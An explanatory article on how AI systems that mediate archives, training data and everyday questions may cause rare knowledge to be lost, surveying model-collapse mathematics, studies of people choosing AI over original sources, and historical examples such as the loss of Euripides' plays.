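# Loss of rare knowledge as AI systems mediate archives and memory

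## What it means for knowledge to be lost, and where AI comes between people and records

Rare knowledge consists of facts, skills, languages and views that few records contain or few people hold, such as a date in a single parish register or a craft with three living practitioners. Societies have always lost some of it to fire, war and damp, and also because people stop copying, teaching or reading what no longer interests them. Since the early 2020s, large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous bodies of text and then produce text, have come between people and the written record. Many people now ask them the questions they once took to a library or a search engine, and some scholars use them to transcribe old documents. These systems could make obscure records accessible to anyone, but they could also make those records easier to forget.

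Much rare knowledge lies in the *long tail* of written text. In a large collection, a few people, places and facts appear constantly, and most hardly appear at all. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes this pattern on the web as roughly Zipfian. In the simplest version of Zipf's law, the item of rank *r* appears 1/*r* times as often as the most common item, so the ten-thousandth item appears once for every ten thousand appearances of the first. Whether an item falls in the tail depends on the collection and has little to do with its importance. Badhe and colleagues observe that a fact that is rare on the general web may be basic to contract law or materials science.

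*Holes in the web*, a 2025 Aeon essay on what the internet leaves out, reports a case from India. Dharan Ashok is chief architect at Thannal, an organisation that revives natural building methods, most of which were passed on by word of mouth. He hoped to learn how to make a particular limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before he could. If a visiting engineer had written the recipe down in Tamil, in a notebook that ended up in a box in a district archive, the technique would still be extremely rare, but someone might be able to recover it.

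### Three kinds of loss

A flood in the archive might destroy the notebook. The notebook might survive but be impossible to find, because its box is labelled "miscellaneous" and the catalogue has no entry for bricks. Or it might be easy to find, but nobody looks for it because no builder thinks an old lime recipe is worth the trip.

Destroyed knowledge is usually gone for good. Recovering it depends on a second copy turning up, or on someone working out the method again from surviving objects such as bricks. Second copies do turn up, but even a celebrated find can be small. *Euripides' Lost Plays*, in History Today, describes a papyrus found in Egypt in 2022 with 78 new lines from what two scholars believe to be lost tragedies by Euripides. Where people carry knowledge only in their heads, it is lost when the last holder dies. Aleida Assmann, a scholar of cultural memory, explains in *Canon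 and Archive* (2010) that oral cultures have no passive store to fall back on, so their memory extends only to what people still perform and practise.

A good catalogue or a lucky search can still bring back a record that nobody can find. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues discuss "undiscovered public knowledge", findings that exist in the published literature without anyone being aware of them. The information scientist Don Swanson coined the term in 1986 and gave the classic example. One set of medical articles dealt with dietary fish oil and another with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes. Together they implied that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, which nobody had proposed. Both sets were already published, but readers had no path from one to the other. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive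 Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson pointed to a controlled trial in 32 patients.

People disagree about whether neglected knowledge is lost. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) counts it as fully lost, because if everybody decides a record isn't worth the effort or expense of seeking out, the "theoretically available information is neglected and useless". An archivist might answer that much of an archive's purpose is to keep unread things. Assmann leaves room for this answer. In a lecture that the student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported, she distinguished removing materials from "preservative forgetting", in which an institution stores objects so that someone may retrieve them later.

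The archivist is right as long as the records last by themselves. Neglect does no permanent harm to paper in a dry room. It becomes dangerous when a record survives only if somebody keeps renewing it, because people who have no interest in reading a text won't copy it either. All literature before printing depended on this kind of renewal, and so does much of the web, where pages vanish when nobody maintains them.

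### What scribes stopped copying

An ancient text lasted only if someone paid for papyrus, ink and a scribe's labour. Most plays by the three great Athenian tragedians did not survive. *The Textual Transmission of Euripides' Dramas* (Finglass, 2020) reports that we have six of about ninety plays by Aeschylus, seven of 123 by Sophocles, and eighteen of around eighty by Euripides.

Finglass finds that most of Euripides' plays fell out of use gradually, judging by the papyri, the remains of ancient copies, nearly all from Egypt. The German classicist Wilamowitz had held that somebody in the second century AD chose a set of plays for schools, and that readers then dropped the others. Nine plays, just over a tenth of Euripides' output, form the group that classicists call the Selection. They account for four of eleven Euripides papyri from the third century BC, 24 of 37 from the first and second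 centuries AD, and 24 of 25 from the fifth to the seventh. The samples are small and many of the papyri come from a single town, but the Selection's share rises across all three periods. Finglass suspects the cause was inertia. Once a play had left the actors' repertoire, reviving it took effort and risked boring an audience, so each generation chose from the plays that the previous one had left available. The other nine surviving plays were preserved by luck, through one fourteenth-century manuscript whose contents go back to a stray volume of an alphabetical edition.

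*Beyond the Canon*, a study of Euripides in ancient education, finds that teachers in Greco-Roman Egypt also made wide use of plays outside the Selection, at every level, but mainly as excerpts or plot summaries. Pupils encountered plays whose full texts were disappearing, but these excerpts and summaries evidently did not create enough demand for new copies of the complete plays.

Chance also caused losses, above all among works with few copies. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulate how medieval French tales of chivalry were copied and lost. In each time step of their model, every manuscript has a small probability λ of being copied and a small probability μ of disappearing. Copying stops after 250 simulated years, and losses continue for another 250. In the version that best matches the surviving manuscripts, λ is about twice μ, so a manuscript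 yields about two copies on average before it disappears.

That makes a work with many copies safe. But each work starts from one manuscript, and in a process of this type with constant rates, the probability that its line eventually dies out is μ/λ, here about one half. Including later losses, Camps and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the works and about 1 per cent of the manuscripts survived. The works that died out tended to do so early, with a half-life of about thirty years. Chance does not explain everything, because real manuscripts are concentrated in a few favourite works more heavily than the simulation predicts. Fashion and the habit of deriving new texts from popular ones may also have played a part. Any claim about AI has to take into account that under ordinary copying, driven by demand and luck, about half of one literature was lost and far more of another.

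### The notebook's passage through AI systems

AI can now be involved at every step between the engineer's notebook and a builder who needs the recipe. The first step is *appraisal*, when an archive decides which records to keep. A model that helps with appraisal might score the notebook by its subject or by its resemblance to records that archivists kept before, and a private notebook about bricks may resemble few of them. An error at this step is the worst, because the archive may throw the notebook away.

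If the notebook stays, someone has to describe it, which for a handwritten source usually means transcribing it. Badhe and colleagues report that language models correct transcriptions of old manuscripts with nearly human accuracy but sometimes insert archaic letters from the wrong historical period. A wrong letter is harmless in most sentences, but in a dialect word for a plant resin it could keep the page out of the results of every search for that word.

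Once a transcript is online, it may enter the text that developers use to train language models. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Over the whole collection, this amounts to minimising the sum of −log *P*(token | preceding tokens). Text outside the collection has no influence on the weights, and text in a poorly represented language has little. Common Crawl, one of the largest public sources of training data, holds more than 300 billion web pages. According to Aeon, 44 per cent of its content is in English and 0.04 per cent is in Tamil, which has more than 86 million speakers.

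A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected adjustment to the weights from a fact is proportional to the fact's share of the training text. The limestone brick recipe adjusts the weights once, while thousands of pages about cement and fired brick adjust them in other directions. The model's best prediction is then often a generic one. Asked about an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France, it may do best by predicting "peasant". A builder who asks about the limestone brick may likewise get a fluent, plausible recipe for some other brick. Larger models retain more rare facts, but each rarer fact is harder to learn than the last.

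With *retrieval*, the system searches a collection when a question arrives and gives the model documents to answer from, so the model doesn't rely only on its weights. This makes a large difference for rare knowledge, because a single copy can be enough. But the transcript must be in the index, and the search must rank it above better-known pages about lime. Badhe and colleagues note that retrieval systems may also favour common material, and that a change in indexing or access rules can immediately change what a model has to draw on.

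Rare items can also drop out when a model answers, even if the model has them. An Aeon essay gives a toy example in which the training text names pizza as a favourite food 60 per cent of the time, pasta 30 per cent and biriyani 10 per cent. Over a hundred trials, the model answers "pizza" more than 60 times and may never answer "biriyani". The essay attributes this to training for prediction, but a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce the original percentages. Steps after that training are likelier causes. One common way of choosing words, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable options, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set total. If that total is 90 per cent, only pizza and pasta remain, so biriyani falls from 10 per cent to zero and pizza rises from 60 to 67. Developers also tune models on human ratings of their answers,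 and Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that this favours generic replies over specific but rare details.

Finally, our builder posts a guide based on the answer, or has a model write it, which makes the guide *synthetic data*, text or images produced by an AI model. The guide contains the common recipe and joins the pages that later models train on and later searches retrieve. Peterson compares such chains to the telephone game, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages people had edited with AI. Researchers fear *model collapse*, which here means the loss of rare items when models train on earlier models' output. They also fear *knowledge collapse*, a narrowing over time of the information people can reach and of what they think is worth seeking. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes knowledge collapse as more likely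 when good AI answers lead people to learn much less for themselves. To put the missing recipe back into circulation, somebody would have to open the notebook, fire a few bricks and publish the result. That would be *fresh data*, new material that people make from their own knowledge or observation.

A digest can outlive its sources even without computers. The Roman architect Vitruvius opens one preface in *On Architecture* by praising the ancients for writing their knowledge down so that it would not be lost. He then lists Greek treatises on individual buildings, including one by Ictinus and Carpion on the temple of Minerva on the Athenian acropolis, now better known as the Parthenon. He gathered what he found useful in the Greek literature into one book. That book survives, but the treatise on the Parthenon is lost, so readers now have only what Vitruvius chose to include. His digest may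 have displaced the treatise, or it may just have lasted longer.

The steps in this chain after appraisal don't affect the notebook itself. If it is transcribed badly, if a model learns little from it, or if a user gets a generic answer, the notebook is still in its box, and one reader could undo the harm by consulting it. But if nobody requests the box, the archive has less reason to keep paying to store it.

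### The question, and what kinds of evidence bear on it

The question is whether these stages, repeated over years, remove rare knowledge faster than people and better search tools restore it. If the record most people consult loses that knowledge, a second question is whether a society's values and beliefs could become fixed because people no longer see the alternatives.

Theoretical models can show which conditions are enough to cause knowledge loss. The chivalric model does this with two rates and a starting copy, and mathematical models of AI training do it with the share of synthetic data in each round. It is always uncertain whether the real world meets those conditions. Experiments can check part of this, since researchers can train a model on its own output and count what disappears. But the researchers choose the training data, and real developers may use quite different data. Tests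 of existing systems measure which rare facts a model gets right today, but a single test can't show a trend.

Observing the web captures actual behaviour at full scale, but it is hard to tell which changes AI caused, because AI arrived alongside many other changes and there is no web without AI for comparison. Cases from archives and language communities can show whether anyone notices a gap and repairs it, but a handful of cases cannot establish how often that happens.

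All of these methods detect neglected or hard-to-find records far more easily than destroyed ones, because a unique record that nobody described leaves nothing to count once it is gone. Classicists can say how much Euripides is missing because ancient writers left evidence of how much he wrote. There would have been no such evidence for the limestone brick if an architect had not gone looking for the man who made it.

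## Mathematical models of training on AI output

The simplest mathematical models of *recursive training*, in which each AI model trains on the output of earlier ones, represent a language model as a list of items and their frequencies. The items might be words or facts. The model learns by counting how often each item occurs in its training text, and it generates text by drawing items at random in the same proportions. Rare items are lost even though this procedure has no bias against them.

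### Why rare items go first

If an item makes up a fraction *p* of the source text, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. In a sample of a million draws, the chance of missing an item is about 1 in 22,000 if it makes up one part in a hundred thousand of the text, 37 per cent if it makes up one part in a million, and 90 per cent if it makes up one part in ten million.

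In the repeated version of this model, each generation's sample replaces the previous corpus. An item with a single copy has *p* = 1/*n*, so its probability of being lost after one generation is about exp(−1), or 0.37, however large the corpus is. If it survives, it may have one copy or several, and each copy has the same probability of being lost in the next generation.

Write *L*(*k*) for the probability that a single copy has no descendants left after *k* generations. Then *L*(1) = exp(−1), and each later value follows from the one before:

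*L*(*k*+1) = exp(*L*(*k*) − 1)

Each copy of an item leaves a random number of successors in the next generation, one on average, and its line has died out by a given generation if all of its successors' lines have. For one copy, the probability of loss is 0.53 after two generations, 0.73 after five and 0.84 after ten. An item with several copies disappears only if every line dies out, and in a large corpus the lines are nearly independent, so the probabilities multiply. The probability of loss after ten generations is therefore 0.18 for an item with ten copies and about one in thirty million for an item with a hundred.

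Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved an equivalent formula, which is exact if the corpus size varies randomly around *n* and a close approximation if it is fixed. They also showed that the time until an item disappears grows roughly in proportion to its number of copies. The chance of loss under the formula above reaches one half after about two generations for one copy, 27 for ten copies and nearly 290 for a hundred. Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words may last through very many generations. Rare knowledge has few copies by definition, so it would tend to disappear sooner.

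Resampling gives each copy one successor on average. A line of copies with that average eventually either dies out or makes up the whole corpus. The medieval tales of chivalry had better odds of survival, with about two copies per manuscript in the best-matching simulation.

This loss can be invisible in totals. If a corpus contains a thousand items that occur once each and ten items that occur a hundred times each, both groups fill a thousand places. After ten generations, each group still fills a thousand places on average, but only about 158 of the rare items remain, averaging more than six copies each. All ten common items are almost certainly still there.

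*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate how long it takes until only one item is left. The expected time is proportional to the size of the corpus multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But however large the corpus is, an item with one copy is more likely than not to be gone after two generations.

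These figures assume that each new corpus is as large as the last and that the model reproduces frequencies perfectly. If the model wrote ten times as much text as it had learned from, an item that appeared only once would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing in the first round. But a sampling method that cuts off improbable options can remove the item immediately. Unlike a model that only counts, a real language model may also garble a rare name it has seen or work out a rare fact from related ones.

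### What fresh data can hold in place

People keep writing new text, and some of the facts they write about change. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, puts both into one equation. Take a set of items of similar rarity, and let *q*(*t*) be the share of them that the model of generation *t* holds correctly. The next model holds an item if fresh data supply it, which happens with probability φ (phi). Otherwise, it can get the item from the earlier model's output, provided that the earlier model held it, that copying preserves it (probability σ, sigma) and that it is still true (probability 1 − *u*, where *u* is the rate at which the world changes):

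*q*(*t*+1) = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − *u*) *q*(*t*)

Setting *q*(*t*+1) equal to *q*(*t*) gives the share at which the process settles:

long-run share = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − *u*))

Suppose fresh data supply a fifth of the items each generation and copying preserves 90 per cent. If the facts never change, the long-run share of items the model retains correctly is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.71. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, it is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.57. Le's companion equation puts the long-run share of facts that survive only in an outdated version at about 15 per cent. The model would still have an answer for 71 per cent of the items, but about a fifth of those answers would be out of date.

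With no fresh data (φ = 0), the long-run share is zero unless copying is perfect. At 90 per cent fidelity, a series of models that starts with every item retains 35 per cent of them after ten generations and 12 per cent after twenty.

φ depends on how rare an item is. If the item makes up a fraction *p* of what people write, *m* tokens of fresh text contain it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. A fairly common item will turn up even in a small amount of new writing. An item that fresh data supply once in a thousand generations has φ = 0.001, and at 90 per cent fidelity its long-run share is about 1 per cent. For the limestone brick, whose last maker is dead, φ is zero unless somebody finds a written recipe and publishes it. Publication would bring the item back, so in this model only items without any outside source are lost for good.

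Le reports that, for simple word-count models, sampling loss and fresh data alone predicted the survival of rare words to within three percentage points. But the equation takes φ as given, and φ might fall if people write less because they rely on AI.

In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proved in a much more general setting that the distribution shrinks to a single point if training includes no fresh data. If it includes any steady share of fresh data, however small, the distribution keeps fluctuating around the true one. The long-run average is then correct, but a rare item may be missing from any particular generation.

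Borkar's proof assumes that each model fits its data exactly. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, stop slightly early for numerical reasons and leave a little noise behind. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that, because of this leftover noise, recursive training with a constant share of fresh data settles on a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the true distribution. With 20 per cent fresh data, 20 per cent of the mixture has been blurred once, 16 per cent twice, 12.8 per cent three times, and so on. Fine structure fades much more than coarse structure. The result concerns the shape of a distribution and doesn't translate directly into lost facts, but it shows that a steady supply of real data need not restore everything.

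### Replacing old data or keeping them

The extinction calculation assumes *replacement*, in which developers discard the old training data each generation, rather than *accumulation*, in which they keep all the old data and add to them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two regimes mathematically in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from several inputs by giving each input a weight. The original examples follow a true set of weights, plus random noise. The first model estimates those weights, and its predictions, with fresh noise added, become new training examples for the next model.

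Let *E* be the average error of the first model. Earlier work had shown that under replacement the *n*th model has an error of *nE*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation the error is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10*E* under replacement and 1.55*E* under accumulation. The terms are squared because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. More data alone doesn't cap the error. If developers discard the real examples but make the synthetic set larger each generation, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly but without limit.

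*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which training on the output of a fixed number of the most recent models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When each generation instead trained on the output of all past models, the distribution deteriorated and then levelled off.

Accumulation is a more realistic assumption than replacement. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, developers don't delete the internet after training a model, and the leading ones have already collected large amounts of human text. But web pages do disappear, and a private copy preserves their contents only for the company that holds it. A new developer collecting text from the live web ten years from now will be somewhere between accumulation and replacement.

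Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied models trained by choosing the settings that make their training data most probable. They proved that such models can stay close to the truth even as the real share of the data approaches zero, if each round has enough samples and small changes in a model's settings cause only small changes in its output. They also constructed a case without this smoothness that can go wrong in the second generation. The real data all lie between 0 and 1, and the first model fits them very well but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. If one of its samples lands there, the next model builds a tall, narrow spike around that sample and ends up far from the truth, even though all the real data are still in the training set. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial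 and think that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately.

When there are several developers, whether a model collapses also depends on whose output it learns from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as points in a network and finds that a model collapses if data from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models. A model that trains only on synthetic data can remain stable if the source of that data is stable.

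### Why the two camps can both be right

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a result that seems to contradict the reassuring ones. Even when only 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, a model can reach a point where more data no longer improve it. They too studied regression, but with a single round of training on a fixed mixture. A share *s* of the examples is synthetic and follows the wrong weights. With plentiful data, the fitted weights approach an average of the right and wrong ones, so they are off by *s* times the mismatch. If *D* is the average squared size of the mismatch, the error therefore approaches

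*s*² × *D*

More data shrink the other parts of the error, but this part remains as a floor unless the synthetic share goes to zero. The floor may be very low when that share is small. It is *D*/10,000 at 1 per cent synthetic data and *D*/4 at 50 per cent. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

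The accumulation theorem assumes that the synthetic examples come from a model that learned from the real ones, so a larger real data set also improves the synthetic examples. Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume that the mismatch stays fixed as the data grow. Their assumption may be better for rare facts, because if every model garbles the brick recipe in the same way, another billion pages about cement won't correct it.

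The two groups also define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Several concern *population risk*, a model's average error over all real data. The right-hand column shows the result of applying each definition to a model that has lost rare facts but is otherwise as good as before.

| What counts as collapse | Does losing rare facts alone count? |
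|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No |
| Average error rises at all | Yes, however small the rise |
| Average error grows without limit | No |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No, if common items stay varied |
| The relation between amount of data and performance changes | Possibly |
| Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | Only if the facts form a cluster |
| The tail of the real data disappears | Yes |
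| The model produces things that the real data would never contain | No |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that error does not grow without limit under accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it stays higher than it would with real data alone. Both results can hold for the same model. Researchers have interpreted one graph differently, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that trained the generator called this collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

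### When the average is fine and the tail is not

Neither theorem settles what happens to rare knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast population risk with *tail risk*, the average error on improbable data only. If the tail makes up a share τ (tau) of all cases, then

average error = (1 − τ) × error on common cases + τ × error on the tail

When τ is small, performance on the tail can get much worse while average performance hardly changes. Suppose each of 10,000 obscure facts comes up once in a billion questions. Together they account for one question in 100,000. A model that lost all of them would still answer the other 99.999 per cent of questions as well as before, and no ordinary test of average performance would detect the loss.

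The linear regression proof can't show whether rare knowledge is lost, because its model estimates a fixed set of weights rather than storing a long list of separate facts. In one experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image models trained on accumulated data still produced varied faces but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Some other guarantees don't require a model to keep rare items. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) analyzes when a model can learn to produce only new, valid sentences of an unknown language if its training data includes its own past output. The answer depends on how strictly success is defined, but a model could meet any of these definitions without ever using a rare word.

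Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear that synthetic data will make future models useless is unrealistic. But they forecast that "Real tail data and modes will be lost", although they don't know how much or how fast, and they expect the harm to fall disproportionately on particular subgroups. They also noted in 2025 that nobody had yet worked out how model collapse, under the definitions unrelated to average error, depends on whether developers replace or accumulate data.

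Plain accumulation seems to preserve rare items fairly well, because their original copies never leave the pool. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem about bell-shaped data, which shows that accumulation with 100 samples per round preserves about 98 per cent of the original variance on average, however long the process runs. Under replacement, the variance goes to zero.

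An item can stay in the pool of training data and still be hard to learn. If later models never reproduce it, then after ten rounds of synthetic text, each as large as the original data, the single copy sits in a pool eleven times the original size. A developer who trains on only a random eleventh of that pool has a 9 per cent chance of including it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, average error seems to stabilise when models train on samples from a growing pool like this, but they knew of no proof.

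Selection is a more serious problem, because developers rarely add synthetic data without filtering them. In Qiao and colleagues' main result, a model generates candidates each round, and a filter admits only those closest to a target that reflects the filter's own limited reference data. Although the pool keeps all its existing data, its variance falls toward zero in proportion to *t*^(−ψ), where *t* is the number of rounds and ψ (psi) is a positive number that depends on the filter. This happens because each filtered batch is less varied than the pool it came from, whereas an unfiltered batch would be about as varied, and the filtered batches gradually outnumber the original data. If ψ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the number of rounds would cut the variance to a tenth.

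Qiao and colleagues have in mind institutions such as hospitals, which may be able to check synthetic records only against data from their own patients. A filter trained on polished English prose to recognize good writing might have a similar effect on dialect records. The proof covers only bell-shaped data and a filter with a single target, so it can't be used to estimate the size of that effect. It does show that keeping all the old data is not enough to protect diversity.

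The loss can also happen before training begins. Statisticians with thousands of possible predictors, such as the activity of different genes, often screen out most of them before fitting a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) showed that screening on labels from earlier models can drop predictors that matter, and that no later fitting on the remaining ones can make up for their absence. Archives face a similar risk when they choose what to keep. Accumulation prevents this loss if the relevant predictors still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data and there are enough data to detect the difference. If the ranking is wrong, adding more of the same data only makes the wrong ranking more precise.

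## Models of people who choose between AI and original sources

New data depend on someone consulting the original sources, and people who can ask an AI system may never do so. Several researchers have modeled this choice, but none has fitted a model to data on rare knowledge.

### A cheaper source without the tails

Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. In each round, 25 people decide how to learn. They can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, like someone who spends a week in an archive. They can pay less for an AI sample, which always comes from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean and so never includes the outer 40 per cent or so of knowledge. Or they can do nothing.

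The latest 100 samples, smoothed into a curve, make up the public's picture of the world. Peterson measures the gap between this picture *q* and the truth *p* with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

*H* = √( ½ ∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x* )

People earn more the further their sample moves the public picture towards the truth. That should protect rare knowledge, because a sample from the tails is worth more when the public picture lacks them. But nobody knows beforehand what a sample will be worth, so people go by earlier payoffs and adjust their estimate for each source:

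new estimate = old estimate + η × (latest payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate η (eta) is 0.05 by default, so people correct a twentieth of their error each time. The subtraction is reversed in Peterson's 2024 preprint, probably by mistake, because someone who expected 0.10 and got 0.05 would then raise their estimate.

Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over. Newcomers assume that the public picture they inherit is complete. They search only within its range, and the limits on AI samples narrow with it. Peterson suggests newcomers may reason that somebody would already have collected the missing knowledge if it had been valuable.

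Peterson uses the term "epistemic horizon" for what a community considers possible to know and worth knowing. Knowledge collapse narrows both this horizon and the knowledge that people readily think with. For example, a team of biologists with access to every record could list far more animals than the public could name in a day. But a doctor trying to work out which animal infected a patient may think only of species on the public's list.

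After nine generations, the distance from the truth was 0.09 when AI cost the same as full research, 0.22 when AI was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. The preprint reports the two discounted distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the distance without a discount. The figure of 2.3 is right, allowing for rounding, and Peterson repeats it in the abstract of the version published in AI & Society in 2025. The figure of 3.2 doesn't match, because 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09, and rounding can't explain the difference.

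In Peterson's model, the loss keeps growing only because of what newcomers assume. When Peterson removed generational change, the public picture lost at most the tails that AI cuts off and then stayed stable. With generational change, the loss was clearly larger, and it was about the same whether a new generation arrived every three rounds or every twenty.

An extreme case shows how the narrowing compounds over generations. Suppose the truth follows a normal distribution and everyone uses only AI, which returns samples from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. Those samples have about 42 per cent of the original spread. If the next generation treats that narrower range as the whole and AI narrows it again by the same proportion, the spread falls to 17 per cent of the original, and then to 7 per cent. This is a harsh assumption, because it means that even people who consult original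 sources search only the range they inherited. In a real archive, a reader can still find something outside that range by accident, for example by ordering the wrong box.

Peterson also found that faster learning can make up for a bigger discount, and that the harm is minimal if AI omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, which is about 5 per cent of the curve. For rare knowledge, that second finding is less reassuring than it sounds. If the public picture were perfect except that it lacked the rarest share *t* of everything, its distance from the truth would be

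*H* = √(1 − √(1 − *t*))

For the rarest thousandth, this is 0.022, about a quarter of the distance in the simulation with no discount. Like average error, this measure barely changes when something as obscure as the brick recipe is lost.

### What AI leaves out and what it makes cheaper

Real AI systems have no fixed cut-off. Peterson asked four models, all now old, what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, and scored how evenly the answers covered a list of 2,693 thinkers and traditions. A score of 1 means they all came up equally often. Answers to the plain question averaged 0.55, and asking for "diverse" philosophers did not help. Naming one of 34 regions in the prompt, such as China or the Islamic world, raised the average to 0.86. Even so, Aristotle came up 4,779 times across all the prompts and the African concept of ubuntu 126 times.

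Peterson's cut-off fairly describes what a user gets from a general question, but the models could produce much more if the user named the right region. However, people whose knowledge has already narrowed are the least likely to know which region to name.

The simulation also gives the discount only to the source without tails. AI can make original sources cheaper too, by transcribing, translating and searching them, and Peterson acknowledges that digitised archives might bring obscure material to more people. The relative price matters most in the model. If archive research costs 100 and an AI answer costs 80, the discount is 20 per cent. If AI tools also bring the research down to 80, the discount disappears and the simulation returns to its best case. But these savings may be uneven. Better search can't find a notebook in a box that nobody has scanned, so the notebook becomes more expensive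 to consult relative to everything else.

### Shared knowledge as a by-product

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a bleaker result without assuming that AI leaves anything out. In their model, people need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as one patient's symptoms. The second is useless without the first. When people work on their own case, they also produce a little general knowledge, which their community shares. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug can post the explanation for others.

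No single contribution noticeably changes the shared stock of knowledge, so people decide how hard to work based only on how much the work helps their own case. If AI gives them accurate advice about that case, they work less and also produce less shared knowledge.

Let *X* be the precision of shared knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's error. Suppose *N* people share what they learn, each makes an effort *e*, and a unit of effort adds λ (lambda) to the shared precision. If *d* measures how much the world changes in each period, then

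1/*X*(*t*+1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + λ*N* *e*(*t*)) + *d*

With *d* = 0.1 and no effort, a community that starts at a precision of 5 falls to 3.3 after one period, 2.5 after two and 0.8 after ten. To stay at 5, it needs 5 units of new information every period.

Effort in turn depends on *X*, because people gain more from working on a case when general knowledge is good. Whether this can end in total loss depends on the elasticity of effort, ε (epsilon), which is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when its return falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when a community has very little shared knowledge, that knowledge falls to zero if ε is above 4 and recovers if ε is below 4.

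The number 4 comes from comparing the effort a community needs with the effort people make. When *X* is small, keeping it steady takes about *dX*² of new information, so halving *X* cuts the need to a quarter. The return to effort is roughly proportional to √*X*, so effort is proportional to *X*^(ε/2). If ε is 6, halving *X* cuts effort to an eighth, which is too little, and *X* keeps falling. If ε is 2, effort only halves, which is more than enough.

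When ε is below 4, more accurate AI still lowers the long-run level of shared knowledge, but not to zero. When ε is above 4, communities that start above a tipping point keep a high level of shared knowledge, while those that start below it eventually lose all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the long-run level drops suddenly to zero for every community, however much it knew at the start. AI advice about individual cases can remain excellent throughout. In the long run, people are therefore best off with moderately accurate AI, at least if they start out knowing a little about their own case.

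Better pooling of human knowledge lowers the tipping point and raises the AI accuracy that a community can withstand. In a larger group, the same effort per person adds more to the shared knowledge, which gives everyone more reason to make an effort. But the returns diminish quickly. For very large groups, squaring the number of people only doubles the AI accuracy they can withstand.

The model reduces shared knowledge to one number, so it can't represent rare facts separately from common ones. But it implies that small groups of people who share knowledge, such as builders who write about lime in Tamil, are more vulnerable than large groups facing the same AI.

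Acemoglu and colleagues show that their conclusions still hold if AI helps to pool human knowledge, provided that pooling doesn't improve too fast as AI becomes more accurate. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models an AI system that combines people's beliefs, and finds that it can't reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. Local systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. On this account, a system for one district's records would probably suit the notebook better than a single system for everything.

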